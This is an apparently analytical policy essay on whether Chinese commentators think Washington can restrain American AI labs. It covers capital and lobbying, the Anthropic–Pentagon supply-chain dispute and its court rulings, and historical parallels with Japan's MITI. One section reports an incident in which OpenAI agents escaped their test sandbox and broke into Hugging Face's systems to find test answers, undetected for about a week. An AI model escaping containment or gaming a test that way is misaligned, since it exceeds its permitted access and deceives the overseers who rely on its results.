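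The planned listing may provide a better test than any of the accusations. A Chinese company that sells shares to the public normally has to disclose its government grants, largest customers and any special shareholder rights. But companies can ask regulators to let them withhold state secrets, so a military contract might not appear.

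## The Chinese view that capital drives American AI and the state cannot restrain it

In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled". The editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a Chinese journal of politics and ideas, later made almost the opposite complaint about the United States, writing that investors had taken over American AI and that government policy followed the investors' interests. Marianne Lu summarised their essay for the ChinAI newsletter in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*.

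Other Chinese authors write in similar terms about "technology capital" (科技资本), meaning the large technology companies and the people who finance them. Taken together, their points imply that an American president who promised to restrain the labs could not do so. In their account, investors want returns, so the labs race each other. The labs spend some of their wealth on lobbying and elections, and the government comes to depend on them for money, technology and growth. Attempts at regulation then fail or produce rules that suit the companies.

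Most of these analysts don't extend the argument to treaties, because they are writing about who holds power in America. The state-linked account Yuyuantantian came closest when it demanded proof that Washington's rules bind American companies.

### The essay on runaway capital

*Beijing Cultural Review*'s editors blame "right-wing capital in Silicon Valley", naming the investor Peter Thiel, for playing up the rivalry with China. They say such people do this to make themselves important, and have used the rivalry to push for export controls on China and deregulation at home.

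The editors present DeepSeek as the alternative. They take its breakthrough with modest resources as strong evidence that innovation does not depend on the amount of capital. Its free models let schools, hospitals and factories run AI cheaply on their own equipment, and its success forced American companies to rethink a strategy built on money and intellectual property. The editors hope that "collective action under socialism" can protect everyday life from the damage that AI developed for profit would do.

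This contrast was easier to draw in 2025. DeepSeek's two huge funding rounds in 2026 suggest that the amount of capital matters to it too. Giving models away isn't especially socialist either, since Meta did it with Llama and OpenAI with gpt-oss-120B. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who runs ChinAI, found some of the essay's comparisons "overly crude", but featured it because he considers the journal an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals.

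The editors cite export controls as proof that business steers Washington, because investors like Thiel wanted them. An American would say the controls prove that Washington can overrule business, and they have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. The essay's deeper problem is that if both imposing the controls and relaxing them to please Nvidia would show the power of capital, nothing Washington does could count against the theory.

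"Capital" in this sense includes companies that want opposite things. In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said that Nvidia and Anthropic disagree over chip exports, Meta favours open models, and start-ups fear safety rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

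### Marxist roots and Chinese readers

The theory behind the essay is older than the AI boom. Hu Ying (2024), who teaches at Sun Yat-sen University's School of Marxism, argues in *数字帝国主义视阈下美国的数字霸权批判* that digital capital naturally concentrates and expands, and that this produced America's "digital oligarchs". Hu calls American digital dominance the newest form of imperialism, an argument that descends from Lenin's account of monopoly capital. The Fudan philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025) writes more cautiously in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* that America's early lead and capital let it set AI's technical path for years, until DeepSeek cast doubt on the monopoly and the expected profits.

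In the Marxist version, the American state was never independent of companies, because it served capital from the start. Other authors think the government has real authority but is losing it. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, takes this second view in *美国AI治理缘何陷入分歧* (2026). She thinks companies should advise on AI rules but must not have the final say on them. She points out that private labs now decide which models to release and who gets early access, although nobody elected their leaders.

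These two versions imply different things about a promise of restraint. A weakened government could recover its authority by passing a law. One that serves capital would promise only what the leading labs wanted, but it might keep those promises very well, particularly if they held back smaller rivals.

The argument also supports the Party's domestic policy. From late 2020 the Party justified its crackdown on Alibaba and other platforms as preventing the "disorderly expansion of capital". Portraying America as a country where nobody prevented it makes that policy look wise. Li Ruixiang (2026), in *美国AI再也藏不住的终极野心，给中国提了一个大醒*, gives the fullest Chinese account of how American technology companies have eroded public power, and concludes that China should use the advantages of its own system to balance innovation with fairness and sovereignty.

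Cai has also written for that domestic audience. Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* covers her article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal, and notes that the journal's primary readers are Chinese politicians and policy specialists. She argued there that the dominance of American companies harms other countries, and someone who read only that article could easily conclude that she thinks capital is all-powerful. In the Guancha.cn interview, however, she focused on how the American government and those companies constrain each other.

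### Investors and the race

In *AI自主发起攻击成“回形针”预演，建立安全护栏已刻不容缓*, a commentary for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, Du Hengfeng (2026) explains why labs neglect safety. The labs are burning money, and their models' abilities determine how much funding they can raise and how much of the market they win, so safety research tends to come later.

The heads of the American labs partly agree. In *综述丨AI发展须降速*, Tan Jingjing (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported controlling its pace. Amodei wanted companies and countries to coordinate, presumably because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

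OpenAI did pause the training of its most powerful models that month, so investor pressure does not make stopping impossible. But the pause lasted a few days and followed an embarrassing incident in which its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, got into American government websites. OpenAI may still resist a limit that lasts for years.

### What the money buys

According to Li, Silicon Valley gave more than $394 million in the 2024 elections, and the main technology companies spent over $100 million on lobbying in 2024 and 2025. Li gives no sources for these figures but is right that the companies spend heavily on lobbying. The Financial Times reported record lobbying by the leading American AI companies in a July 2026 article that the newspaper *Al Bayan* carried in Arabic.

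However, the 2024 federal elections cost roughly $15 billion, so Li's figure is less than 3 percent of the spending. Musk alone gave more than $250 million, the most of any donor in the country. Yet in June 2025, after the two men quarrelled, President Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies.

Li also describes how technology companies lobbied for a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules. That campaign is a good test of their power, because they wanted the ban badly and a friendly party controlled Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. The companies got part of what they wanted in December, when Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold federal money from states that keep them. But the order cannot repeal state laws, such as the one California passed in September, which requires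 large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Lobbying may matter more when companies ask for regulation. Another Xinhua report, Wu Xiaoling's *如何监管人工智能 美国业界分歧加剧* (2026), describes the rules that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in the summer of 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block dangerous models. Hassabis preferred an industry body supervised by the government, and Altman wanted an American-led version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Wu reports fears that such systems would favour companies with large legal and safety teams.

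Wu took that criticism from the American news site Axios and from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. American conservatives outside the government make it too. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, writes that big business doesn't need to capture the rules because it created them. Chinese and American critics who agree in this way often rely on the same American reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

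### Who depends on whom

The claim that the government depends on the labs has good support. In *Infrastructural Capture*, Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) describe a loop in which federal agencies hand core functions to technology companies and so become more dependent on them. The China Daily columnist Li Yang writes in *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026) that AI construction now drives so much American growth that politicians are afraid to slow it.

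The companies also depend on the government. Cai lists what they need from it, including building permits, energy, research funding, public contracts and export licences. That may be why their leaders have become so polite. Alpert (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*, compares the lavish praise for Trump from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the deference Chinese technology leaders show Beijing. Huang would have had less reason to flatter Trump if capital ruled the state. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) calls the relationship both close and conflictual, which I think is more accurate than saying that either side is winning.

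Nvidia's chip sales in 2025 show both kinds of dependence. In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia stopped the sales and wrote off $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction, and in July, after he met Trump, the government said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Washington was able to impose a very costly restriction on one of the world's most valuable companies within days, but kept it for only three months.

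### Missing laws and existing powers

Chinese critics make their strongest case when they write about federal law. Under Trump's June 2026 order, the government tests the most capable models for national security risks. In *AI狂飙“失控” 美式监管追得上吗？* (2026), a report by the Shanghai broadcaster 看看新闻Knews, Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI research institute, calls the scheme a gesture for markets and the public. Companies can decline to take part, the results are secret, and the government has few ways to act on bad ones.

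Sing Tao Daily's *科技巨頭籲監管AI 特朗普和國會不急於行動* (2026) blames political deadlock in Washington for the lack of federal action on AI, even as the heads of the labs warn about the dangers. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* says the federal government has completely reversed its attitude to AI rules. The institute also argues that AI companies' familiar warnings about China make any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic.

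But a government that doesn't regulate AI companies may be unwilling rather than unable to do so. Tan reports that on 14 September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and wise president. In the same series of posts, he said that the government had powerful criminal and regulatory tools to use against AI companies. His boasting of this power while refusing to use it fits poorly with the view that capital has overpowered the state, though he may still be a difficult partner for an agreement.

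The government has used some of those tools, most visibly against Anthropic in 2026. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. Trump could then have stopped TikTok, but he repeatedly postponed enforcing the law.

The limits on these powers matter more for a promise of restraint than campaign donations do. Export controls cover the transfer of technology to foreigners, so they are poorly suited to capping a training run inside the United States. No federal statute expressly lets a president set such a cap. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. A lab could use the same reasoning to challenge an order to stop training.

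A promise that rests on an executive order can also end when the president leaves office. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back. A Chinese negotiator therefore has good reasons to doubt an American promise about training even if investors have no influence. Congress could remove much of that doubt by passing a law, but the Marxist theory implies that Congress would never pass one against the companies' wishes.

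### The agents that got out

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. According to 科创板日报's *OpenAI失控AI内幕曝光* (2026), OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were the intruders.

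Chinese commentators mostly treated the incident as a failure by the company and its industry. Du compared it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, because the models had pursued a high score without regard for limits that nobody had spelled out. He blamed competition for the weak safeguards and called for independent tests before release, but did not present the incident as a defeat for Washington. He noted that Hugging Face had used a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu to trace the attack.

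Peng criticised the government more harshly, saying that America usually builds the market first, suppresses its competitors and deals with safety afterwards, so regulation was bound to lag. Xiao discussed the letters that members of Congress sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and asked who had authorised private companies to decide what risks were acceptable.

In *当Agent 越过沙箱，AI 竞赛还能只谈能力吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), Wang Lingyi warned readers not to turn the episode into science fiction. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the test, and the attack relied partly on exposed passwords and ordinary software flaws. Wang still concluded that companies could not decide alone how much risk society should bear.

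By late September, after further incidents, Li Yang was expressing the capital-driven view in China Daily. He wrote that capital and computing power were growing at "breathtaking speed" while the institutions meant to manage them stayed "fragmented and largely voluntary". But he also recommended mandatory tests, prompt disclosure and emergency shutdown systems, which would be pointless if he thought the American state could not restrain its labs.

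The incident is weak evidence that the government had lost control, because the government had never tried to supervise the test. It is better evidence of how little Washington can see of what AI companies do. For about a week, OpenAI itself did not know what had happened, so a government that relied on its reports would have learned nothing. More honest companies or less greedy investors would not fix that.

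### How widely Chinese analysts hold the view

Few of these authors hold the view in its full form. The table lists the scholars and essayists first, then the state media.

| Author | Position | View of Washington's power over the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Editors of *Beijing Cultural Review* | Journal editors | Policy follows technology capital |
| Hu Ying | Marxism scholar, Sun Yat-sen University | Digital oligarchs are central to American imperialism |
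| Li Ruixiang | Essayist | Companies shape the rules, but also serve American dominance |
| Xiao Qian | AI governance scholar, Tsinghua University | Companies' power is outgrowing their accountability |
| Cai Cuihong | America specialist, Fudan University | Government and companies constrain each other |
| Peng Jiahao | Researcher, Shanghai AI research institute | Voluntary tests will probably achieve little |
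| Li Yang | Columnist, China Daily | Oversight is weak, but binding rules could help |
| Tan Jingjing and Wu Xiaoling | Reporters, Xinhua | No verdict; they report the American debate |

Xiao and Cai, the two specialists whose work is closest to policy, are among the more moderate. The strongest claims come from Marxist theory and from essays about the flaws of American democracy. Li Ruixiang describes the companies both as usurpers of public power and as the "core tools" of American digital dominance.

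These few published texts are weak evidence of what Chinese experts believe. Most appeared between June and September 2026, when American labs were admitting to repeated accidents and Chinese editors had strong reasons to print criticism of the labs. A Chinese official who privately thinks Washington could quickly shut down a lab would have little reason to publish that view.

I know of no survey that has asked Chinese AI experts whether the US government could hold American AI labs to a promise. A useful survey would ask separately whether the government could block a release, stop a training run, and keep either restriction in force under the next president, because an expert could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the other two.

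## The Chinese view that American labs serve Washington

Since June 2013, Chinese writers who describe American technology companies as tools of Washington have been able to cite American government documents. That month Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked slides about PRISM, a programme through which the agency collected emails, chats and files from nine American internet companies, including Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook. The companies denied that the agency had direct access to their servers, but they handed over users' data under secret legal orders.

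A Chinese state magazine soon named eight American companies, including Cisco, IBM, Google and Microsoft, as "guardian warriors" that had penetrated China's networks. China's central government procurement list included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014.

Snowden's documents also showed the NSA acting without the companies' knowledge. The agency tapped the links between Google's data centres abroad, and it intercepted Cisco routers on their way to customers to plant surveillance tools in them. Google responded by encrypting the links, and Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Whether Cisco cooperated hardly matters to a Chinese official buying a router, but it matters much more to one judging an American promise of restraint, because breaking into a company's network does not show that the government could make the company's engineers stop work.

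### Contracts, bans and chips

The labs' military work gives Chinese writers more recent evidence. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested, and Washington did not punish it. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all had Pentagon contracts. Yang (2026) wrote in China Daily's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* that the US military had reportedly used Claude in its operations against Venezuela and Iran.

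American labs also shut out Chinese customers. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based, arguing that China's government could compel such companies to help its intelligence services. No public evidence suggests that Washington ordered either ban. Chinese readers may still see the labs as doing the government's work without being asked, as many Americans say Chinese labs do.

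The labs' support for chip controls is weaker evidence than it seems that they serve Washington. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey of Chinese commentary, cites a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that selling advanced chips to China would be like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". But Amodei was criticising the Trump administration, which was letting Nvidia sell more chips to China. A company that lobbies its government for a harsher policy is pursuing its own aims, whether profit, safety or patriotism.

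### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is a much better test, because officials told a lab to do something it did not want to do. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic was already deeply involved in military work. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked it to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and attack targets without a human. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and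 that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon still objected in principle to a supplier setting them. On 9 January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

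Distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that the company might interfere in a later one. Amodei assured them that Anthropic had no objection to what they had done.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Although that label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, he said he might instead treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

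Two days later Amodei publicly refused, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ban and OpenAI's deal

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

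Hegseth's post was more dangerous to Anthropic than losing its government contracts, and came closer than anything else in the dispute to stopping a training run. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also work for the military. If officials had enforced the post literally, Anthropic could have lost the data centres where it trains Claude.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon soon afterwards. According to Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, it accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause but negotiated safeguards, including keeping its models in the cloud and placing its own security-cleared engineers in the Pentagon. OpenAI said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot check the wording because the full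 contract is not public. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, notes that OpenAI could enforce these limits only by ending the contract, a right that Anthropic had also thought it had.

Officials kept talking to Anthropic even as they punished it. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal notice, the Pentagon's chief negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, after Anthropic announced its powerful Mythos model, Amodei discussed working together on the model with senior White House officials, and the NSA reportedly began using it.

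### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the label on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. One law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. Congress had foreign companies such as Huawei in mind when it passed both laws. According to Duffy, the Pentagon had never publicly labelled any company under the 2010 law, and the government's only public use of the 2018 law was against Acronis, a Swiss company with Russian ties.

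In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while she considered the case, and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon had justified the label in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The remaining justification was distrust of a company that had criticised the Pentagon in the press. The judge found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors to boycott it. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. The government said it would appeal, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

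Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label while the case proceeded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court upheld the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, rather than for its views on regulation.

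The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that she read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that she also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to choose between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the same supply chain risk label.

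On the Pentagon's side, Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides, the label stands under the 2018 law, while the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott.

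### How Chinese commentators read the dispute

Most of the Chinese commentary dates from late February and March, before either court had ruled on the merits, so the commentators were reacting to what Hegseth threatened rather than to what the government was later able to enforce.

Some Chinese commentators saw the American state crushing a company. The business site TMTPost, in an article translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, argued that idealists like Anthropic would end up "under the wheels of power" and that the race to AGI had never had a neutral zone. The research firm Weijin, quoting an American commentator, asked whether any technology company was truly safe in such a political climate. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers think China settled years ago whether AI companies can limit what the army does, because Chinese AI companies never pretended they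 could.

Others blamed Anthropic for its own predicament. They argued that American labs had described AI as a matter of national security to win contracts and keep Chinese competitors out, which strengthened the government's claim to control the technology. Anthropic, which had barred Chinese-controlled firms as a security risk, now had a similar label. Gao Lingyun, a Chinese researcher quoted by the Atlantic Council, said that national security had become "a political tool" for making companies serve the government's interests. Several writers also applied a familiar American criticism of Chinese AI to American AI, asking why anyone should trust it if Washington can compel access to it.

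State-affiliated outlets often emphasised disorder. The news site The Paper described a split between Silicon Valley and Washington, and noted that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Rosen reports that some state-affiliated commentary took the quarrel as proof that military-civil fusion gives China an advantage. The Atlantic Council points out that Beijing has an obvious interest in portraying American AI policy as chaotic.

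These readings support the instrument view to very different degrees. If the state had to crush Anthropic, the company was independent until then. Public disorder is also hard to reconcile with labs that simply follow orders. The trap reading fits the instrument view better, because it explains how a company could strengthen the state's control over it while pursuing its own interests. One columnist on the news site Guancha rejected the instrument view almost entirely, arguing that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands and so draws "red lines in both directions", against Chinese labs and against the Pentagon.

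Some commentators also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause training if its models reached certain danger levels. They took this as evidence that state priorities always override company ethics. But the Pentagon had demanded freedom to use Claude, which is a separate matter from pausing training. Competition with other labs explains the decision at least as well, which would make the decision better evidence for the view that capital drives American AI.

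### What the refusal and the punishment prove

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that it was not a state agent. It turned down an explicit order from the Defense Secretary and put the resulting loss of business at billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It then sued the government and won one of its two cases. ChinaTalk quotes a user of a Taiwanese forum who asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the Chinese army how it could use his models. No Chinese lab is publicly known to have done so.

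The punishment shows that Washington can hurt a company that defies it. Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post, and defence contractors began looking for other suppliers before any court could act. A lab with less money, or one that depended on government contracts, might have given in. The appeal ruling makes the threat more believable next time, because a company can now receive the label just for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

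Yet the government never made Anthropic supply Claude on its terms. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, so nobody knows whether a court would have allowed it. He had less need to use it because OpenAI was willing to sign.

None of this shows that Washington could stop a training run. The 2018 law lets an agency refuse to buy a product and keep it out of work that contractors do for that agency. A company under the label can still train any model and sell it to everyone else. Hegseth's boycott might have deprived Anthropic of its computing power, but the judge found no legal basis for that measure.

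### Enlisting one lab and restraining them all

The capital-driven view and the instrument view contradict each other only in their strongest forms. Washington's attack on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars counts against both of those forms, because a government controlled by investors would probably not have attacked the company, and a government that already controlled the company would not have needed to. The two views can be combined in a weaker claim, that Washington can enlist the labs in its rivalry with China but cannot restrain them.

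Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, comes close to this position in Yang's article. He argues that punishing companies for keeping their safety limits leads the industry to put contracts ahead of those limits. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University adds that companies must now put national security ahead of ethics or face sanctions. If they are right, this pressure makes labs less careful as well as more useful to the Pentagon.

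Competition between the labs helps explain this combination, because it makes them easier for a government to enlist and harder to restrain. To get an AI model for its classified networks, the Pentagon needs only one capable lab to agree, and it can play the labs off against each other. A limit on training would have to bind every lab, including the most reluctant. If Anthropic had refused to stop a training run, OpenAI's agreement to stop would not have made up for that refusal.

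But the claim that Washington cannot restrain its labs is too strong. In the summer of 2026, export controls took Anthropic's best models off the market, a costly restraint on a leading lab. The government has no comparable law for training, but Congress could pass one.

The two rulings suggest how a training limit would fare in court. Judges rejected Hegseth's boycott because he had no authority for it, but the appeals court read the 2018 law generously once the Pentagon cited national security. A lab would probably struggle to overturn a training limit that Congress had clearly authorised, but would have a good chance against one that a president announced on social media.

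### Which American promises remain believable

The table compares how a Chinese official might judge four possible American promises, depending on which view the official holds.

| American promise | Capital drives the labs | The labs are instruments | Washington can enlist but not restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military will not let AI fire weapons without human approval | Fairly believable, since it mainly binds the government | Believable only if Washington means it | Doubtful, after the Pentagon punished a lab for seeking a similar limit |
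| No lab will release models that can hack well-defended networks | Doubtful, because releases bring in revenue | Believable, but the NSA may keep using them | Believable while it also keeps the models from China |
| Washington will tell Beijing about serious accidents | Doubtful, since labs may hide them from officials | Possible, but officials may leave things out | Doubtful, since labs have little reason to report them |
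| No lab will exceed a cap on training | Believable only if the leading labs want the cap | Believable for public projects, but not for secret ones | Least believable |

A Chinese official who sees the labs as instruments of Washington would mainly worry about deception. Inspectors could ease that worry if they had access to military projects as well as commercial ones.

Anthropic's Mythos model shows why a promise about releases might do little to reassure Beijing. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public because it was so good at hacking, and gave access only to selected organisations. Within weeks the NSA was reportedly using it. American officials could truthfully have described the restriction as cautious, but a Chinese official would have seen that America's main electronic spy agency had one of the country's most capable hacking tools.

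## Earlier misjudgements of state and industry: Japan and the Cold War

A Chinese official who learned that the NSA was using Mythos might assume that Washington and Anthropic had planned it together, even though the company was suing the Pentagon at the time. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) suggested in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that governments often make this kind of mistake, seeing each other's behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". He developed the idea in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

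Jervis's main explanation is unfamiliarity. Officials know how much bargaining, confusion and disobedience go into their own government's policies, but they see only the results of another government's work, so they look for a rational plan behind it. They also dislike admitting that an event doesn't fit their theory. In the late 1880s, for example, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively, and each government assumed the other's agents were carrying out official policy.

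The same mistake occurs outside diplomacy. Jervis cites research on labour disputes in which each side wrongly believed that the other took orders from a distant headquarters. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each thought the other party was more disciplined. These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show how often governments make this mistake, and sometimes a rival really is following a plan.

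The American belief that Chinese labs act for the state and the Chinese belief that American labs serve Washington both fit Jervis's hypothesis. The Chinese view that the American state cannot control capital is the opposite error, because it underestimates a rival government's control. The Marxist version of this view still imagines coordination, but among investors rather than by the government, because it treats "capital" as a single actor with a single purpose.

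### Japan Inc.

In the 1970s and 1980s many Americans believed that Japan's government ran its companies. In 1970 the consultant James Abegglen compared Japan to a conglomerate, with the government as its headquarters and the big companies as its divisions, but he said the divisions had considerable freedom and competed with one another. People who used the popular label "Japan Inc." mostly overlooked that freedom and focused on the government's role as headquarters.

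The most influential scholarly account was Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), about the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Johnson argued that a small, talented bureaucracy chose the industries Japan needed and helped private companies build them. Until 1964 MITI controlled access to foreign currency, so companies needed its approval to import technology or raw materials. Later the ministry relied more on "administrative guidance", meaning requests without legal force. If a company ignored a request, officials might be slow to approve something else it wanted.

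Johnson's own book shows how harsh this could be. In 1965 MITI told steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metals refused. The ministry then threatened to restrict the company's imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel, and Sumitomo gave in.

Other companies defied MITI and got away with it. In the early 1960s MITI wanted fewer carmakers and sought a law that would let it reorganise the industry. Honda, then known for motorcycles, hurried its first cars onto the market in 1963, and the bill failed in parliament. In 1969 Mitsubishi announced a car venture with Chrysler, although MITI had been trying to keep American carmakers out and to merge Japanese ones.

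In *The Misunderstood Miracle* (1988), David Friedman studied Japan's machine tool industry, where the trade and industry ministry, MITI, kept trying to make companies merge or specialise. Most carried on as before, and small, flexible producers made Japan a world leader. In *The Business of the Japanese State* (1987), Richard Samuels studied coal, oil and electricity and found an arrangement he called "reciprocal consent". Companies gave the state a say over their markets, and in return the state left them in control of those markets.

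Scott Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995) covers MITI's high-technology projects from 1975 to 1993, including the Fifth Generation AI project, which MITI launched in 1982 to build computers that could reason. The project alarmed Americans, and the Pentagon began its own large AI programme the following year. But Japanese companies thought the project had little commercial value. Although they sent researchers, they refused to share the cost, so MITI had to pay for it. The project ended a decade later with few products that anyone wanted to buy.

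Johnson and his critics disagree less than their reputations suggest, partly because they describe different decades. MITI was strongest when companies needed foreign currency and licences that only it could provide. By Callon's period, the big electronics companies needed little from it. Cases of defiance are also better remembered than the many times a company quietly did as MITI asked. But they show that American negotiators could not assume companies would comply.

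### A promise about chip prices

In 1986 the US government asked the Japanese government to promise that its industry would show restraint. Japanese companies had captured much of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip. Prices had collapsed in 1985, and nearly every American producer stopped making DRAM. American companies accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, which in this dispute mostly meant selling below cost.

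According to Irwin, an economist who has written a history of the dispute, slumping demand caused most of the damage. Japanese companies were also losing money and laying off workers. But American law gave the US chip industry a reason to blame the Japanese state. The industry's trade association wanted to use Section 301 of the Trade Act, which until then had been used only against foreign governments' policies. If Japan's success had come from shrewd private investment, the association would have had no case. The US government was itself spending about ten times as much as the Japanese government on semiconductor research, mostly for defence.

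The two governments signed a five-year agreement on 2 September 1986. The wording of Tokyo's promises varied a great deal, as the text in GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986) shows. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.)

| Subject | What Tokyo undertook |
|---|---|
| Chips exported to America | To monitor costs and prices, and take "appropriate actions" under Japanese law to prevent sales below each company's fair value |
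| Chips exported to other countries | To "monitor, as appropriate" costs and export prices |
| Foreign chips sold in Japan | To "impress upon" Japanese companies the need to take advantage of opportunities for foreign suppliers |

In a secret side letter, Tokyo recognised the American industry's "expectation" of slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, at a time when foreign companies held about 8.5 percent. Washington treated this as a commitment, but Tokyo denied that it was one. The Americans also believed that Japan had promised to prevent dumping everywhere, although the text mentions only monitoring for other countries.

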